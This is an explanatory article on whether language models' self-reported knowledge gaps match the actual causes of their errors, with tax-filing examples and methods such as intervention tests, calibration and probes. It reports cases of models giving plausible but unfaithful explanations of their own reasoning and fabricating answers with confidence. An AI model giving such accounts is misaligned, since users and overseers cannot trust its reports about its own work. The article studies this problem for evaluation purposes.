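# Do language models' lists of their own knowledge gaps match the causes of their errors?

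## What would it mean for a model's list of its gaps to be faithful?

A language model is a program that continues text in a way it learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do agents, which work through many steps with tools such as files, code and search. Because all of them make mistakes in fluent prose, people often ask a model to state what it is unsure of, what it does not know, or what information it lacks for a task. The reply is a gap list. A gap list can read well and still be unrelated to the causes of the model's errors.

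Suppose a woman asks a model to work out her federal income tax for 2026. She gives her filing status and wages, and says that she gave $600 in cash to a food bank and takes the standard deduction. The model returns a figure that is $72 too high. When she asks what it is unsure of, it lists whether she had other income, whether she is 65 or older, and whether she paid into a retirement account. Each of these can change a tax bill, but none changes hers, because she is forty, with no other income and no retirement account, as the calculation already assumed. The figure is wrong because the model applied the 2025 rule, under which a taxpayer who took the standard deduction could not deduct a donation. From 2026 she can, up to a limit. The model's list did not mention this rule.

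The woman is made up, but chatbots have made this mistake. The Finance Buff, a personal-finance blog, gave four leading chatbots a tax problem that included a $1,500 cash donation, and all four got it wrong. Three of them would have been right without the donation.

### More text, not a reading from an instrument

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. It produces a list of its gaps in the same way as it produced the tax figure. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the list depends on whatever made the figure wrong. Training may have created such a dependence, but only tests can show whether it did.

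Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of a model's explanation not matching its computation. Researchers traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another determined the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do them another way.

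Expressions of doubt can also come from the training text. In the small models of *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026), the frequency of phrases like "not sure" followed the conventions of their training text. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia, where hedging is rare, almost never hedged, even about impossible events. This may not carry over to large chatbots, which go through much further training. But with both kinds of model, as *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out, the standard interface gives the reader only the finished text, though the computation may contain signals that mark a fabrication.

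### The forms a gap list takes

The most general form is a standing description, in which a model writes about its weaknesses with no particular task in view. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested such self-descriptions by measuring how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations and asking each model to predict its own rates from a description of the situation. The predicted and measured rates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of +0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the evaluations concern conduct, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, but one concerns ability across academic subjects, which comes close to a list of gaps. Subjects that were hard for one model in that evaluation were mostly hard for the others, so a model's measured results correlated at +0.83 with the other models' average results, but at only +0.06 with its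 own predictions.

The list in the tax case applies to a single answer, as does a plain statement of doubt, in words ("probably") or as a number ("60% sure"). Researchers call such statements verbalised confidence. Models often omit them where a reader would most want them. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 67% of questions about the sources of news articles and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

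A model can also express a gap by asking the user a question. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a tax-filing benchmark from Columbia University, withholds some of each taxpayer's facts, and a simulated taxpayer discloses one only when the agent asks for it specifically. The best agent on the strictest measure, running Claude Opus 5.5, got every checked field right in 64.0% of filings. That score doesn't separate errors caused by questions the agent failed to ask from errors caused by rules it misapplied.

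An agent may write a limitations section at the end of a long job. This section has to cover more than a list attached to one answer, because the agent chose its own steps and the reader has usually watched none of them. It should include omissions such as a form the agent never opened or a check it skipped.

### Faithful, plausible, calibrated, useful

The vocabulary comes from older work on explaining the outputs of AI systems. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that produced the output. They suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. In their hypothetical example, a judge reads such an explanation for a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and mistakes it for the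 model's real reasoning.

Both terms apply to gap lists. A gap list is plausible if it sounds reasonable to a reader. It is faithful if its items cause the model's errors and it leaves out no important causes. Something is a cause if correcting or supplying it would make the answer right. The way to test this is to make the change and check the answer, since reading the list more carefully isn't enough. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. *MetaFaith* (2025) uses "faithful" differently, for wording that matches a model's internal confidence. That sense concerns how much doubt the model expresses, not what the doubt is about.

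Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. In symbols, where *ŷ* is the model's answer and *y* the correct one, a model is calibrated if

P(*ŷ* = *y* | confidence = *p*) = *p*

for every value of *p*. Of the answers that a calibrated model marks "80%", to use the figure that Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, choose, four in five are correct. This is a property of many answers taken together, and it has nothing to do with reasons. Suppose the model in the tax case had written "60% sure, because I don't know your age", and suppose that six in ten of the answers it marks this way are right. The number is sound and the reason is wrong. The reverse can happen as well: a model might write "95% sure, but check the rule on donations" when far fewer than 95% of such answers are right, and so be badly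 calibrated while pointing at the true cause. Calibration does not even guarantee that a number helps to find the errors. A model that is right on 60% of questions and writes "60%" under every one of them is perfectly calibrated, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones.

A list is useful if readers do better with it than without it, but a useful list need not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights words in its input, supposedly to show what mattered to its decision. It highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when its output is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights are related to the system's reasoning. Gap lists could work the same way. If a model happened to write longer lists under its wrong answers, readers could use the length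 to spot likely errors, even if the items were irrelevant.

Faithful items can be useless, for instance when they arrive after the tax return has been filed, and they can also be implausible. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) describes a return with $26,000 of taxable income on which Claude Opus 4 calculated the tax from the percentage brackets and got $2,789. The tax authority requires people with taxable income under $100,000 to look up the amount in a printed table, which gives $2,792. The faithful item would have been "I may have used the formula instead of the table". Many readers would dismiss that as a quibble because they would expect the two to agree.

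When a plausible list of gaps differs from a faithful one, there is some reason to expect a model to give the plausible one. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that training on human ratings may work against faithful self-explanation. The argument makes sense because raters who cannot see the cause of an error can reward only what sounds convincing.

### False items and missing items

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and would fail a strict standard. For a list of gaps, precision and recall can measure that degree. Precision is the share of listed items that are real causes of the model's errors, and recall is the share of real causes that are on the list.

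In the tax case, precision is 0 out of 3 and recall is 0 out of 1. If the woman also had $400 of bank interest that she forgot to mention, "other income" becomes a real cause, so precision rises to 1 out of 3 and recall to 1 out of 2. The answer is then right only if someone repairs both faults, which is one reason why establishing causes takes care. A model can always raise recall by listing more items, but the list then takes more of the reader's time. If the model adds ten more items here, one of which is the donation rule, recall is complete and precision falls to 2 out of 13.

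In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) found both failures in six recent models. They gave each model 91 short tax cases and asked whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. On intact cases, the models reported a missing fact 80% of the time. The facts they cited included filing status, adjustments to income, and age or blindness, similar to the invented list above. A strict reader of the statute could demand these facts. But when asked to calculate the tax on the same cases, four of the six models came within 10% of the correct amount 89 to 97% of the time, so the missing facts seldom prevented those four from giving a good answer.

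To look for omissions, the two researchers planted contradictions, such as a sentence saying that a couple files jointly in a case that also has them filing separately. The same four models gave the tax for the original case, before the contradiction was added, 63 to 76% of the time. They had no room to comment, but they could leave the answer blank when the facts could not settle a case, and they rarely did. When asked separately to check the facts instead of calculating the tax, they flagged 75 to 83% of the contradictions. Evidently, what a model lists depends a good deal on how it is asked.

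Precision or recall alone can make a model look much better than it is. In *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models questions that were hard because a document was missing, the question was ambiguous, or the task was beyond the model. The models had to pick the matching remedy. Llama-3-70B, now an old model, had a recall of 0.97 for ambiguity but a precision of only 0.39. Ambiguous questions made up about 38% of the benchmark, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have done about as well. For tasks beyond its ability, the model's recall was 0.02.

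### What can cause an error, and what "missing information" can describe

Many requests for a gap list cover only missing information, which excludes other causes of error.

| Kind of cause | Example from a tax case | What would repair it | Does "missing information" describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent fact | The user never gives her income | The figure | Yes |
| Ambiguous request | "My tax" may or may not include state tax | A word from the user | Yes |
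| Unread material | A wage statement sits unopened in the folder | Opening the file | Yes, though it is within the model's reach |
| Reasoning slip | A total goes on the wrong line | Redoing the step | No |
| Learned shortcut | The bracket formula replaces the required table | Following the instruction | No |
| False belief held with confidence | Last year's rule on donations | The current rule | Only for someone who knows the rule has changed |

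Researchers use the term data uncertainty for cases where a question has no single answer because it is ambiguous or leaves out facts. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* found that chatbots responded to such questions by making their own assumptions about who the user was and what the user wanted. The other standard category, model uncertainty, covers questions that have an answer the particular model cannot reach. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) separates the two by supplying a clarification. If the model's uncertainty then drops sharply, the wording of the question was probably the cause.

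Models can make reasoning errors even when they have all the facts they need. Bock and colleagues supplied every taxpayer detail needed for 51 fairly simple returns, and the best model of mid-2025 still got fewer than a third entirely right, though agents have improved a great deal since. Asking the taxpayer for more information could not have prevented those errors. The same is true of the errors that *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) classes as recoverable, where the model fails on one wording of a question but succeeds on another that need not add any facts.

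A learned shortcut is an association from training that overrides what the question requires. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. To study such errors, the researchers wrote 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two scientists and a fact that ruled one of them out. They also tested the facts behind each choice in two separate questions. Depending on the model and its settings, models answered both separate questions correctly in 36 to 80% of the cases where they chose the wrong scientist. They answered both incorrectly in at most 5.5% of those cases.

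Another result shows a problem with the definition of a cause. When the researchers put the two scientists' profiles into the prompt, the errors nearly vanished; Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its low thinking setting went from 699 errors to 5. Because supplying the information corrected the answers, the definition counts a lack of information as a cause, even where the model could already produce the relevant facts on request. A gap list with the item "I lack their biographies" would fit the definition but still misdescribe many of these errors. The definition is workable, but it identifies what would fix an answer, which can differ from what went wrong inside the model.

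False beliefs are the hardest gaps for a model to list, because it already has an answer and doesn't notice that anything is missing. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examined questions that depend on a word's special local meaning but don't include its definition. The study measured how well three confidence signals separated wrong answers from right ones, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For common words with a new meaning, the signals from DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.557, 0.557 and 0.463. The model already had a different meaning for these words, and its confidence gave little warning that its answers were wrong.

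Anthropic traced one way unwarranted confidence arises in Claude. A circuit that is active by default leads Claude to reply that it has too little information. When a name is familiar, another feature suppresses that circuit so that Claude can answer. This suppression can happen even when Claude has no other information about the person, and Claude then makes something up.

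## How can one find out what actually caused an error?

People usually explain a failure by reading the record of it and naming what went wrong. When an agent fails, another model often reads the finished run and attaches a label such as "did not verify its work". In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that such a label cannot separate a cause from something that merely accompanied the failure. They point to a catalogue of agent failures whose compilers found that verification failures are also frequent in successful runs, so an agent that skipped a check and then failed may well have failed for another reason.

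The alternative is to change one thing, run the model again and count how often it is right. For an item *i* that might appear on a gap list,

effect(*i*) = P(correct | *i* supplied) − P(correct | irrelevant text of equal length supplied).

Both probabilities are measured as fractions of repeated runs, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An item counts as a cause if its effect exceeds a threshold, which the experimenter should fix in advance. Comparing the model's list with these causes gives the list's precision and recall.

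*Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) defines a similar quantity, the drop in the error rate after a specified intervention, but does not subtract the effect of irrelevant text. Boman cautions that a positive value shows that the intervention reduces error, but not that the experimenter has found the only root cause. This caution applies to both versions.

### A worked example

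The woman with the food-bank donation can again serve as an example, with invented numbers. Without added text, the model gets her tax right in 20% of runs. Its list of knowledge gaps has three items, and for each one the experimenter adds a sentence that supplies the missing information. Another sentence gives the 2026 rule on donations, which the list doesn't mention. The irrelevant text is a sentence of the same length about a museum's opening hours.

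| Text supplied | Share of runs correct | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | – |
| Museum's opening hours | 24% | – |
| A: she is forty | 25% | +1 point |
| B: she has no other income | 22% | −2 points |
| C: she has no retirement account | 20% | −4 points |
| D: the 2026 donation rule (not on the list) | 85% | +61 points |

Adding A to the bare question raises accuracy by five points, only one more than adding the museum's opening hours. With a threshold of 10 points, D is the only cause, so the list's precision and recall are both still zero. Even with D in the prompt, the model is wrong in 15% of runs, so some other cause remains, perhaps an arithmetic mistake.

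The threshold has to be larger than chance variation. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of A's effect is about six points, so an effect of one point can't be distinguished from chance. Reducing that standard error to one point would take about 3,700 runs per condition, whereas 20 would be enough to detect D's effect. On an ordinary budget, the test can find large causes but will rarely detect small ones.

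### Why the irrelevant text is there

Extra text can raise or lower a model's accuracy even when it is unrelated to the question. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that random documents raise the accuracy of two older models, Llama 2 and MPT, when the document containing the answer is next to the question. When that document was further away, random documents lowered Llama 2's accuracy. An experimenter who only compared accuracy with and without a supplied fact could therefore credit the fact with a gain that any paragraph would have produced, or miss a real gain that the extra text had cancelled.

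The correction can change the estimated effect by a couple of points. Alkiek, Jurgens and Vydiswaran (2025), in *Instruction Retrieval at Inference Time for Small Language Models*, gave five small models instructions that GPT-5 had written for the kind of problem being solved. On medical exam questions, the models' mean accuracy rose from 64.3% to 74.9%. Instructions drawn at random from the same collection lowered it to 62.3%, so the formula gives an effect of 12.6 points rather than 10.6.

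The irrelevant text must be chosen carefully, because models may use it. In *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026), a model did worse when it read a set of candidate solutions than when it solved the problem afresh. Much of the loss remained when the researchers swapped in solutions to unrelated problems, but 104 of the 192 wrong outputs then matched one of the off-topic answers in the prompt. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) requires the irrelevant text to have exactly as many tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text) as the helpful text. Its example pairs a question about the capital of France with the sentence "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." This sentence matches a helpful fact in both form and length, but it also shows the model another capital, which it might give as its answer.

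### Facts that help only together

In the version of the case with $400 of forgotten bank interest, the model needs both the interest and the donation rule. To use invented numbers, it might answer correctly 3% of the time with irrelevant text, 4% with the rule alone, 3% with the interest alone and 85% with both. The two items together raise accuracy by 82 percentage points, but the rule alone raises it by only one point and the interest alone by none, so testing them one at a time would identify neither as a cause.

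Removing items one at a time catches this case. The experimenter starts by supplying everything, and accuracy collapses if either the rule or the interest is then removed. But removal fails when two items do the same job. If the prompt contains both the text of the rule and a worksheet that applies it, removing either one changes nothing because the other is enough. Adding items one at a time would have found both.

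Testing every combination of candidate items would show which ones caused the error, but ten items have 1,023 combinations, including 45 pairs, and each combination needs its own runs. A common compromise is the Shapley value, which averages an item's contribution over all the orders in which the items could be added. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates this value for interacting steps in an agent's run, though its validation uses synthetic cases where the answer is known beforehand.

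### Planted gaps and natural ones

D is in the table above only because the example is invented. With a real error, someone has to think of the donation rule before anyone can test it. This doesn't affect precision, because the experimenter can test everything on the model's list. But a cause that nobody thought of is missing from both the list and the set that the list is compared with, so measured recall is either correct or too high.

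To know every cause of an error, the experimenter has to create the causes. The experimenter takes a question the model answers correctly, removes a fact, and checks that accuracy falls and that it recovers when the fact is restored. This check is needed because the model may know the fact anyway. The taxpayer details withheld in TaxLab and the documents missing in ConfuseBench, Liu and colleagues' benchmark, are gaps of this kind. For agents, the largest collection that Pakhomov and Nijkamp discuss has 12,326 labelled failures, each made by injecting one error into a recorded run.

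Planted gaps are a poor sample of natural ones. Removing a sentence creates a missing fact, whereas natural errors can also come from false beliefs or learned shortcuts. The removal may also leave a clue, such as a reference to a form that is no longer there, and a model could list that gap without being good at noticing gaps that leave no clue. Experimenters also usually plant one gap at a time, so their tests miss causes that produce an error only in combination.

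The test also can't show how common each cause is relative to the others, because its builder decided that. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had this problem when they studied which channels deliver successful attacks on agents. In the collection they studied, 84.9% of the successful attacks came through responses from online services. But 84.6% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way, so the first figure mostly reflects the makeup of the collection rather than anything about the agents.

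Researchers can intervene on natural failures if they give up on finding every cause. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collected 62 failures of small models doing back-office work for a simulated online shop. Each failure was systematic, meaning the agent also failed most fresh attempts at the task. A diagnosing model read the failed run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the shop to its state just before that step, made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They compared its success rate with the rate when the agent repeated its own original action, a control that serves the same purpose as the irrelevant text. With Grok 4.7, the best of 13 diagnosing models, the replacement raised the success rate by 51.3 points over this control. For five of the failures, no model proposed a replacement that repaired the run.

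The score requires no human labels or model judge. But it gives credit for any repair that works, and Canale and Soulis note that a working repair need not match the earliest cause of the failure. The score can therefore show that a diagnosis includes a real cause, but not that the diagnosis is complete.

Restoring an agent's surroundings exactly is also difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored them and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. Although the saved copies were identical, the continuations differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tool failures were rare and in 20 when they were more common. This happened because the copies didn't include the position in the stream of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. Canale and Soulis avoid the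 problem by using an environment without randomness, and they check that every earlier observation recurs exactly before they intervene.

### Inferring the cause from disagreement

*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* starts from natural uncertainty and uses intervention to check a diagnosis. The researchers sample ten answers to each question and measure how widely they spread, using entropy:

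U(*Q*) = −Σ P(*v*) log P(*v*),

where P(*v*) is the share of the ten answers equal to *v*. They keep questions with a value above 0.89. A six–four split between two answers passes, and a seven–three split just fails. A second model, o1-mini, then reads the question with its ten answers, which the prompt attributes to someone called Tom, and decides whether the question is unclear, Tom lacks knowledge, or both. Where knowledge is lacking, o1-mini also names the missing concept.

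To check the labels, the researchers had a model rewrite each question more clearly, sampled ten new answers and measured how much the entropy fell. They used two older models and two question sets: AmbigQA, which has many ambiguous factual questions, and OpenBookQA, which covers elementary science.

| Questions and model | Fall when labelled "unclear question" | Fall when labelled "both" | Fall when labelled "missing knowledge" |
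|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order is the same in every row, and it held when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers. So the labels carry some information about the cause, but not much, because clarification also helped a good deal where the question was supposedly clear. In the last row, the advantage of the "unclear" label is only four points. One reason may be that the rewriting prompt allowed the model to add real-world facts, so a clarification could also supply knowledge. Lower entropy also doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, since a model can become more consistent in giving a wrong one.

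The researchers also tested the named concepts more directly. For physics and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, they searched the web for a passage on the missing concept and put it before the question. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2% in physics and from 37.0% to 74.1% in chemistry, while Llama 3 8B gained only about six points in each. When o1-mini wrote the passage instead, GPT-4o's gain fell to 14.3 points in physics and 0.4 in chemistry. The gain evidently depends a lot on the passage, and because the study didn't test an irrelevant passage for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from diagnosing the missing concept correctly. A good page on acids may help with a chemistry question even if it doesn't cover the concept the model lacked.

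The design is also limited for studying gap lists because it examines only questions that the model answers differently across runs. If the model applied last year's donation rule in all ten runs, the entropy would be zero and the design would exclude the question from diagnosis.

### Errors that rewording repairs

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* includes consistent errors and tests whether errors can be corrected without giving the model any facts. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions, then repeated each one in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. They call an error a confabulation, instead of a recoverable error, if no version corrected it and the model never expressed doubt.

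When the model was told to give only an answer, 62% of errors were recoverable and 36% were confabulations. When it was also told that it could say "I don't know", the recoverable share was about the same, at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4%. Most of the remaining errors were now cases where the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once.

These results complicate the intervention test because supplying a fact also changes the prompt's wording, and many errors sometimes disappear when only the wording changes. Adding irrelevant text controls for this only partly, because it lengthens the prompt without rephrasing the question. A careful experimenter would therefore try a few paraphrases of the question before concluding that the model lacked the fact.

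The two classes are an imperfect guide to whether a model can reach the knowledge it needs. Gemma answered the median recoverable question correctly in only 17% of paraphrases, and Llama in 13%. One correct answer is enough to class an error as recoverable, so a lucky guess counts. Testing more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a recoverable error but never the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on the share of errors where the knowledge is out of reach. In practice, the labels stabilized after about ten paraphrases.

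Existing methods that add outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they detected, and the researchers suspect that the added text often lacked the missing fact. Alkiek and colleagues found a similar pattern with small models. They sampled five answers per question, then asked the ones a model always got wrong again, adding various kinds of help. They counted a question as fixed only if three new answers were all correct, and subtracted the share fixed by asking again without help. Background knowledge fixed 20% of the always-wrong medical questions, while extra thinking or voting among several answers fixed under 7%. Most questions stayed wrong with every kind of help except text that stated the missing fact. A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a listed gap did not cause the error, because the added text may have covered the right topic but left out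 the fact the model needed.

### Supplying authoritative text

Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026), in *Semi-Automated Detection of Gaps in LLM Security Knowledge*, look for gaps in whole subjects. They gave five models complaints that consumers had sent to a US financial regulator and asked whether each one described an impostor scam or, in a separate test, identity theft. The models answered once without help and once with each of several explanations from consumer-protection bodies. The researchers compared the answers given with and without each explanation using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. A model passed if kappa was at least 0.85 for every explanation, meaning that its answers barely changed. The reasoning is that authoritative text shouldn't much change the answers of a model that already knows what the text contains.

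The method takes little work because it can be used without knowing the correct answers. On impostor scams, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed and were also the most accurate of the five models tested, while the three older models failed. All five failed on identity theft.

The identity theft results also show why the formula counts correct answers rather than changed ones. Without an explanation, 72% of the complaints that Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged were real cases of identity theft. All eight explanations lowered that figure, to as low as 51%, while the share of real cases it caught stayed about the same or rose. Chai and colleagues observe that the explanations focus on the effects of identity theft and don't define it clearly. The answers changed because the explanations were poor guides, so the change isn't evidence that the model lacked information they contained. GPT 5.5 had the opposite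 problem. Six of the eight explanations barely changed its answers, yet only half of the complaints it flagged were identity theft.

### Gap detectors that disagree

Grading gap lists against an existing method for detecting what a model doesn't know would be faster than supplying information and rerunning the model. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six such methods on multiple-choice questions, using older models of up to 70 billion parameters. The methods included reading the probability of the answer, asking for a confidence score, training a classifier on the model's internal activity and asking the model whether it needs more information. The paper then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect what a model knows, such as adding spaces, introducing typos, shuffling the answer options or showing one simple worked example.

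The changes altered which questions the methods flagged. Zhao and colleagues score the overlap between two sets of flagged and unflagged questions from 0 to 1. The method closest to a gap list asks Mistral 7B whether it needs more information. Its score was 0.74 with added spaces and 0.04 with an added worked example, apparently because the model copied the example's reply, "No".

Different methods applied to the same model and prompt agreed on as few as 7% of questions, whereas two coin tosses would agree about half the time. Agreement can fall this low because some methods flag nearly every question and others almost none. Some of the instability may come from the models, whose answers also changed when the order of the options changed. Whatever its source, the usual summary score doesn't show this instability. Asking Mistral 7B to judge its own answers scored 0.50 with both the original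 and the altered prompts, but the overlap after shuffling the options was only 0.46, so the method was about as accurate as before on a substantially different set of questions.

### What remains hard

When an error comes from faulty reasoning, the experimenter has no missing fact to supply. In a sample of 40 uncertain physics and chemistry questions from *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, 23 stayed wrong after the named knowledge was added to the prompt, mostly because of lapses in logic or long calculations. In one acid–base problem, for example, some answers confused an amount with a concentration and others had arithmetic errors.

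One can test whether a slip caused an error by inserting a corrected step, but that step also solves part of the problem, and a large enough hint will lead a model to the right answer whatever went wrong before. *InT* (2026) has a model find the first critical error in a solution and write a step to insert before it, with the instruction not to give away the exact answer. Canale and Soulis are stricter, allowing only a single action and deleting any free text in it so that the diagnosing model can't pass on a plan. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) splits a task into parts and supplies a right answer, a wrong answer or no answer for each, which helps to separate a weakness in one part from errors inherited from earlier ones. These methods are easier to apply when the task has clear steps, which a free-form answer may lack.

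Many errors can also be fixed in more than one way. Supplying the text of the donation rule would fix the error in the woman's tax, and so might a worksheet or an instruction to look up what changed in 2026. If a gap list includes "tax law may have changed this year", someone has to decide whether that refers to the donation rule or is too vague to count. Applying the formula doesn't settle this, because the experimenter must first choose a sentence to supply for the item, and that choice may determine the result.

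Researchers often leave such decisions to a model. In *EDGE* (2026), which studies runs containing several errors, one model judges whether a correction removed an error and another judges what changed afterwards. Such judges make mistakes, which can make a faithful list look wrong. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained models to state whether they had relied on information in the prompt, and checked the statements by removing the information and comparing the answers. The researchers examined six cases in which a model seemed to have left out an influence. In five, the answer had stayed the same in substance, but the judge failed to match "rain" with "raindrops", or "Le Bourget" with "Paris, France". It therefore labelled information as influential when the model didn't need it, and marked correct statements as omissions.

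## Does a model have any knowledge of its own gaps to report?

The intervention test can show that a gap list omits the cause of an error, but not why. The model's computation may have contained a sign of the problem that the model didn't report, in which case better prompts or training might help. If there was no sign, the model could have named the cause only by luck or from general knowledge, such as the fact that tax rules change every year.

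### Where a signal could be

The most obvious evidence to check is the probability that a model gives to its answer. On a multiple-choice question, it might answer B with a probability of 0.95, or with a probability of only 0.35 when C has 0.30. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, a research report on the forum LessWrong, explains that these probabilities correlate with correctness. A model has no access to the probabilities themselves, but it may have access to something inside it that correlates with them.

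An experimenter can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model for its confidence. The remaining option is to examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to the next token. Researchers record activations for many right and wrong answers and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer note in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition* (2026) that probes generally estimate confidence better than prompting alone.

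A model writing a gap list doesn't have access to ten samples of its own answer or the output of a probe. An experimenter may therefore find a signal in these that has no effect on the list.

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) provided early evidence that models have some knowledge of their own gaps. It studied P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being true, and P(IK), the probability it gives to knowing the answer. These probabilities partly predicted whether the model's answers were correct.

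Later work tested whether models act on their confidence. In the Delegate Game, which the LessWrong report describes, a model tries to maximize its team's correct answers by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The researchers had already asked the model every question outside the game, so they could correlate its decisions to pass with its earlier errors. A score of 1 would mean that it passed on exactly the questions it had got wrong. Most of the models scored above zero, but the best reached only 0.32. Even that may overstate the ability, because a model can guess that a question is hard from surface cues such as its length. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), which also avoids self-reports, found increasingly strong evidence of this ability in leading models released since early 2024.

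### Trivia questions and missing definitions

How well a model's confidence signals its errors depends heavily on the kind of error. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 trivia questions and asked for an answer and a confidence score together. In a separate call they asked how likely the answer was to be true, and they sampled three more answers to measure agreement. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* used similar signals on 456 questions about invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, each with the definition left out.

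The table gives the AUROC of each signal.

| Signal | Trivia, DeepSeek Flash | Trivia, Claude Sonnet 5 | Missing definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.617 |
| Probability of being true, asked afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 | – |
| Agreement across samples | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.616 |

A third signal in the definitions study, the entropy of the sampled answers, also scored 0.616. An AUROC of 0.617 means that for a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the model expressed less confidence in the wrong one about 62% of the time.

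The trivia scores rest on only nine errors by DeepSeek and eight by Claude, counted after Meyer and colleagues corrected the scoring by hand and dropped one disputed question. The true scores could easily be 0.05 or 0.1 lower, but they are unlikely to be as low as 0.62. The gap between the tests therefore looks real, although the two sets of questions differ in more ways than the missing definitions.

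Even on trivia, comparing repeated samples did not reveal every error. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three additional samples, and Claude repeated two of its eight. These included wrong answers about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. Stated confidence also depended on how the researchers asked for it. When they reworded the request but kept the answers fixed, scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4 to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Someone who checked only answers below that threshold would have checked a somewhat different set after each rewording.

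The same researchers had DeepSeek write short biographies with a confidence score for each claim. Its average confidence was 0.92 for claims that Wikipedia supported and 0.83 for claims that Wikipedia contradicted. Only five claims were contradicted, and one of them had a confidence of at least 0.9. The scores were lower on average for contradicted claims, but a reader who saw 0.83 beside a sentence would probably not suspect it.

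### Why a familiar word raises no doubt

One of the contracts in *When Local Definitions Are Missing* defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit. Another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. GPT-5.6-terra was asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit. It answered incorrectly when it saw only the reporting clause and correctly once it had the definition. The clause was written for readers who had already seen the definition, and it makes sense with the ordinary meaning of the word, so nothing in it suggests that another meaning is needed.

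A model has more chance to notice a problem when a word is unknown than when a familiar word has a new meaning. Without definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% of questions about redefined common words wrong, compared with 25% for invented words and 15% for words with their usual meaning. GPT-6-astra showed the same order, at 37%, 13% and 4%. Invented words are the rarest of the three, so rarity doesn't explain the errors. The models could instead be relying on the usual meanings of the redefined words.

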